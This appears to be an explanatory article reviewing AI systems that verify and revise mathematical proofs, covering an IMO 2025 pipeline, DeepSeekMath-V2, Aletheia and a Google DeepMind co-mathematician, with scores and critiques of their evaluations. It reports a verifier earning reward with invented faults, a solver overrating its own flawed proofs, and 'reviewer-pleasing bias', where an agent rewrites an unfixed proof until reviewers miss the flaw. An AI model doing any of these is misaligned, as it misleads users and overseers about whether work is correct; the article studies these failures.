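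A critical error is a false statement or fallacy that breaks the proof's logical chain. One example is concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, which fails for 3 > 2 and 2 > 0. The verifier explains the error and skips the steps that rely on it, but still checks independent parts of the proof, such as the other cases in a proof by cases.

A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete. For example, a solution might swap a limit and an integral without showing that the swap is valid. The verifier explains the gap, assumes the step's conclusion is true, and checks the rest of the proof. One report can therefore cover several faults, whereas a critic that stops at the first error would need a new round for each.

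A major gap that nobody can fill ruins a proof, but a minor one may just mean the argument is concise. Huang and Yang found that their verifier sometimes reported gaps too small for a mathematician to care about.

### The 2025 olympiad pipeline

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems that require full proofs. Huang and Yang's pipeline uses one model in every role, and they tried it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5:

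1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour above reaching a final answer.
2. It reviews and improves the solution without any report from the verifier.
3. The verifier checks every step and writes a bug report, which quotes each faulty passage, classifies the fault and explains it.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the report and deletes objections that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution using the report, and the new version goes back to step 3.
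6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes verification five times, and rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

The verifier's prompt forbids it to correct errors or fill gaps, so its report only explains what is wrong, and the solver has to find the repair. If the solver disagrees with an objection, it is instructed to reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.

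If the verifier misses a certain flaw half the time, and its checks are independent, the flaw survives five checks once in 32 tries. The rule also rejects some correct proofs, since one that the verifier wrongly faults 10% of the time passes all five checks only 59% of the time. In practice, the checks come from the same model and will miss some of the same flaws. Huang and Yang observed that the verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure the miss rate.

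The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of the three models. The baselines come from MathArena, an independent evaluation project that had each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick the best one for human graders to score.

| Model | Best of 32, score | Pipeline, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 |

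Huang and Yang give the pipeline's accuracy as about 85.7%, but five problems out of six is 83.3%. The baselines seem to be percentages of the olympiad's 42 points (38.1% is 16 points). On that scale, 85.7% would be 36 points, or full marks on five problems and one point on the sixth. Huang and Yang offer the proofs themselves, not marks from independent graders, as evidence that the five solutions are correct.

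A second test provides strong evidence of a large gain. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. The system scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. Those scores would have ranked 3rd and 92nd among 434 human participants.

The cause of the gain is less clear. The best-of-32 baseline shows that drawing many drafts and letting the model choose among them was not enough. But Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, which Huang and Yang consider too few for a typical IMO problem, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. If no draft has room to finish the proof, drawing 32 will not help much. Step 2 gives the model a second token budget, and Huang and Yang saw noticeable improvement at that step, before the verifier was used.

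The total amount of computation is also unclear. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" and repeated the verification rounds as often as they judged sufficient. In their first experiments, the pipeline solved two of the problems with hints, such as a suggestion to try induction. It later solved both without hints, but with more computation. Huang and Yang didn't test the extra rounds without the bug report, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the critique from that of the additional thinking.

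### Training a critic to give true reasons

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier instead of relying on a prompt. Experts scored proofs of competition problems: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier writes an analysis of the faults it finds and then a score s′. If the experts' score is s, it earns

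R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

As in the RefCritic experiments, a verifier can give the correct score for unsound reasons, and it can earn the full reward even when it invents the faults it reports. So experts also rated the analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. An analysis whose reported faults are all invented should get a rating of 0 and earn no reward, even if its score is accurate.

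The meta-verifier assesses only the objections that an analysis raises. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that raises none, even if the proof contains obvious errors. It therefore discourages false alarms but not missed errors, which the score reward has to discourage.

After the verifier was trained to earn high ratings from a meta-verifier, the average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. The same meta-verifier supplied these ratings, so the analyses may have improved by less than the figures suggest. The verifiers from before and after this training are close to what is needed to test whether true explanations help a solver, because their scores are equally accurate but their reasons differ in quality. Shao and colleagues did not compare the revisions that resulted from each verifier's critiques.

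The same training then taught the solver to critique its own proofs. Previously, when asked to write and assess a proof together, the solver tended to rate its proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The new reward weights the verifier's score for the proof at 0.76 and the solver's self-assessment at 0.24. The table shows the total reward when the meta-verifier fully accepts the self-assessment.

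| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fault always pays better than hiding it, but fixing it pays better still.

### How far the proofs improve over rounds

Shao and colleagues tested revision on the 31 problems of the IMO Shortlist 2024. The solver wrote a proof and a self-analysis, then received both in a new prompt and revised the proof. This continued until the solver gave itself a perfect score or had made eight attempts. They ran 32 separate sequences per problem. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. The proof that the solver rated highest scored well above the average of the 32, so selection also helped.

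The scores came from a vote among analyses by DeepSeek's own verifier, and the solver had been trained to write proofs that maximise that verifier's scores. Some of the rise may therefore reflect proofs that score higher without being more correct. Further attempts also give the solver more tokens to work with. It often identified its proof as invalid but had reached the limit of 128,000 tokens, so a second attempt might have helped even without any analysis, which the study did not test.

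For the hardest problems, the team combined revision with a large search:

1. The solver writes 64 proofs, and each receives 64 analyses.
2. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight analyses, preferring those that report faults.
3. The solver writes one revised proof from each pair, and the new proofs join the pool.
4. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

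A full search generates 64 + 16 × 512 = 8,256 proofs for a single problem, and over half a million analyses if every proof gets 64. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

Because a proof must pass all 64 checks, faults the verifier invents matter even if its explanations never help a revision. If the verifier wrongly objected to a correct proof 5% of the time, and the checks were independent, that proof would pass all 64 about 4% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would pass 53% of the time. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks.

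These results show that a language model can recognise a good olympiad proof reliably enough to guide a search, but they don't show that the written analyses guided the repairs. The system would be well suited to testing this, because each revision starts from a proof and one analysis. Replacing the analysis with only its score would measure how much the explanation helps. To measure how much revising itself helps, the revisions could be replaced with the same number of new proofs.

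### Aletheia: repair or start again

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) introduced Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent for research mathematics, in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. It runs on Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends more computation on reasoning. Luong and Mirrokni (2026) describe its design in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*. A generator proposes a solution and a verifier checks it. A correct solution becomes the output, one that needs minor fixes goes to a reviser, and a critically flawed one sends the generator back to the beginning. The agent can also report that it has found no solution.

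Aletheia scored 95.1% on the advanced set of IMO-ProofBench, which has 30 hard olympiad problems, while the July 2025 version of Deep Think scored 65.7%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. Most of that difference comes from a better model with more computation, since Luong and Mirrokni show that the January 2026 version of Deep Think reached about 90% without the Aletheia agent. The remaining five points amount to one or two problems. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia scored about 46% and Deep Think at most about 38%.

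Luong and Mirrokni report that Aletheia achieved its olympiad score with less computation than Deep Think needed for its best results, so extra computation can't easily explain Aletheia's lead. However, the comparison doesn't isolate any one part of the agent. Aletheia can search the web, filter its own answers and start again, and any of these might account for the lead.

### What experts found in Aletheia's proofs

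In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 open problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a study they describe in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). The Decoder gives the experts' results for the 200 answers that they could clearly grade:

- 137 were fundamentally wrong.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a trivial reading of the question.
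- 13 were correct and answered the question as intended.

Only 6.5% of these answers were useful, even though a verifier had checked them. The difficulty of the problems explains much of this. Suppose the solver can solve 2% of a set of open problems, and the verifier accepts every correct proof but also accepts a wrong proof on 20% of the other problems. Correct proofs would then make up only 2/(2 + 19.6), or about 9%, of the accepted answers. The same verifier would look excellent on problems that the solver usually gets right. The 50 trivial readings are a different kind of failure, because a proof of the wrong statement can still be valid at every step.

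An improved Aletheia did much better on FirstProof, a set of ten unpublished research questions from February 2026. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions with different base models. Both returned solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four.

| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
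| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

The main result, six out of ten, counts the better solution to each problem, which the team chose using its own expertise. The experts accepted nine of the 12 solutions that the two versions returned. For a mathematician who has to read the output, that is far better than 13 in 200, although the two rates come from different problems and different models.

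As a final check, the team had Deep Think critique each solution and label it correct, fixable or wrong. Deep Think rejected one solution to problem 3. It labelled version A's solutions to problems 5 and 7 fixable and revised them. Experts accepted the solution to problem 5, but the one to problem 7 still had a fatal flaw after revision. It relied on the claim that a space with a certain kind of symmetry has an even Euler characteristic (a number that summarises its shape), but did not establish the finiteness conditions that this claim requires.

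Human experts also disagreed about when a gap disqualifies a proof. For problem 8, none of the seven experts found an error in version B, but most thought two of its steps were vague. Five considered the proof acceptable after minor revisions, and two considered it incomplete. This disagreement carries over to a verifier trained on expert scores.

The loop may have mattered on problem 7, where version B's correct solution took about ten times as much computation as the team had seen before, partly because it needed more exchanges with the verifier. The loop was not necessary on problem 10, where two researchers matched version A's result with much less computation by manually sampling solutions from the public Deep Think model and combining the best parts.

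### Reviewers that must all agree

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that works alongside a mathematician. Coordinator agents run separate lines of work, and each writes a report. Several reviewer agents criticise the report, the coordinator revises it, and the same reviewers read the next version. The work counts as finished only when all of them approve. If the coordinator can't satisfy them, it can escalate the problem, and the user then sees a warning that the report may contain unresolved issues.

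Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question in group theory, which is whether every finite group has a description by generators and relations in which removing any relation makes the group infinite. The coordinator was looking for evidence against the claim when a reviewer noticed a method that might prove it. The coordinator then wrote a proof, but a reviewer found a flaw in it. Lackenby read the proof and the critique and realised, "Hang on a second, I know how to fill that gap." With his correction, the system wrote a complete proof.

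The critiques helped twice here, once by suggesting a new approach and once by showing an expert exactly what was missing. A step score could not have done either. But this is a single success that the developers chose to present, and in the second case a person made the repair.

The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the system uses, scored 19%. The developers credit parallel lines of work, enforced review and better tools, but did not test them separately. Their system also had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, while the usual test of a single model has a fixed token budget.

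Zheng and colleagues describe two ways the loop fails. In the first, which they call "reviewer-pleasing bias" and say is relatively rare, an agent cannot fix a flaw and keeps rewriting the proof until the reviewers no longer detect it. Repeated rounds of checking make this more likely. If a flaw passes five independent checks once in 32 tries, and the solver rewrites the proof ten times without fixing it, with each version going through the five checks, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − (31/32)^10, or 27%. In the second failure, the loop never reaches agreement and the reasoning gets worse with each round.

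### Systems that check the objections or store the results

Newer systems address some of these problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real. The second agent checks for false objections, as Huang and Yang's report review and DeepSeek's meta-verifier do. In Danus, many agents work in parallel to build a shared graph of facts, and a verifier must accept each fact before other agents rely on it. A fault then affects only the claims that depend on it, and the system can keep the rest.

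These designs still rely on language models to judge proofs. *Turing Agent* (2026) distinguishes this review from formal proof checking, in which a program such as Lean tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. A formal checker gives oracle feedback on each step, but it can only confirm the statement that someone has formalised, so it would not by itself have caught the 50 Erdős answers that solved an easier question.
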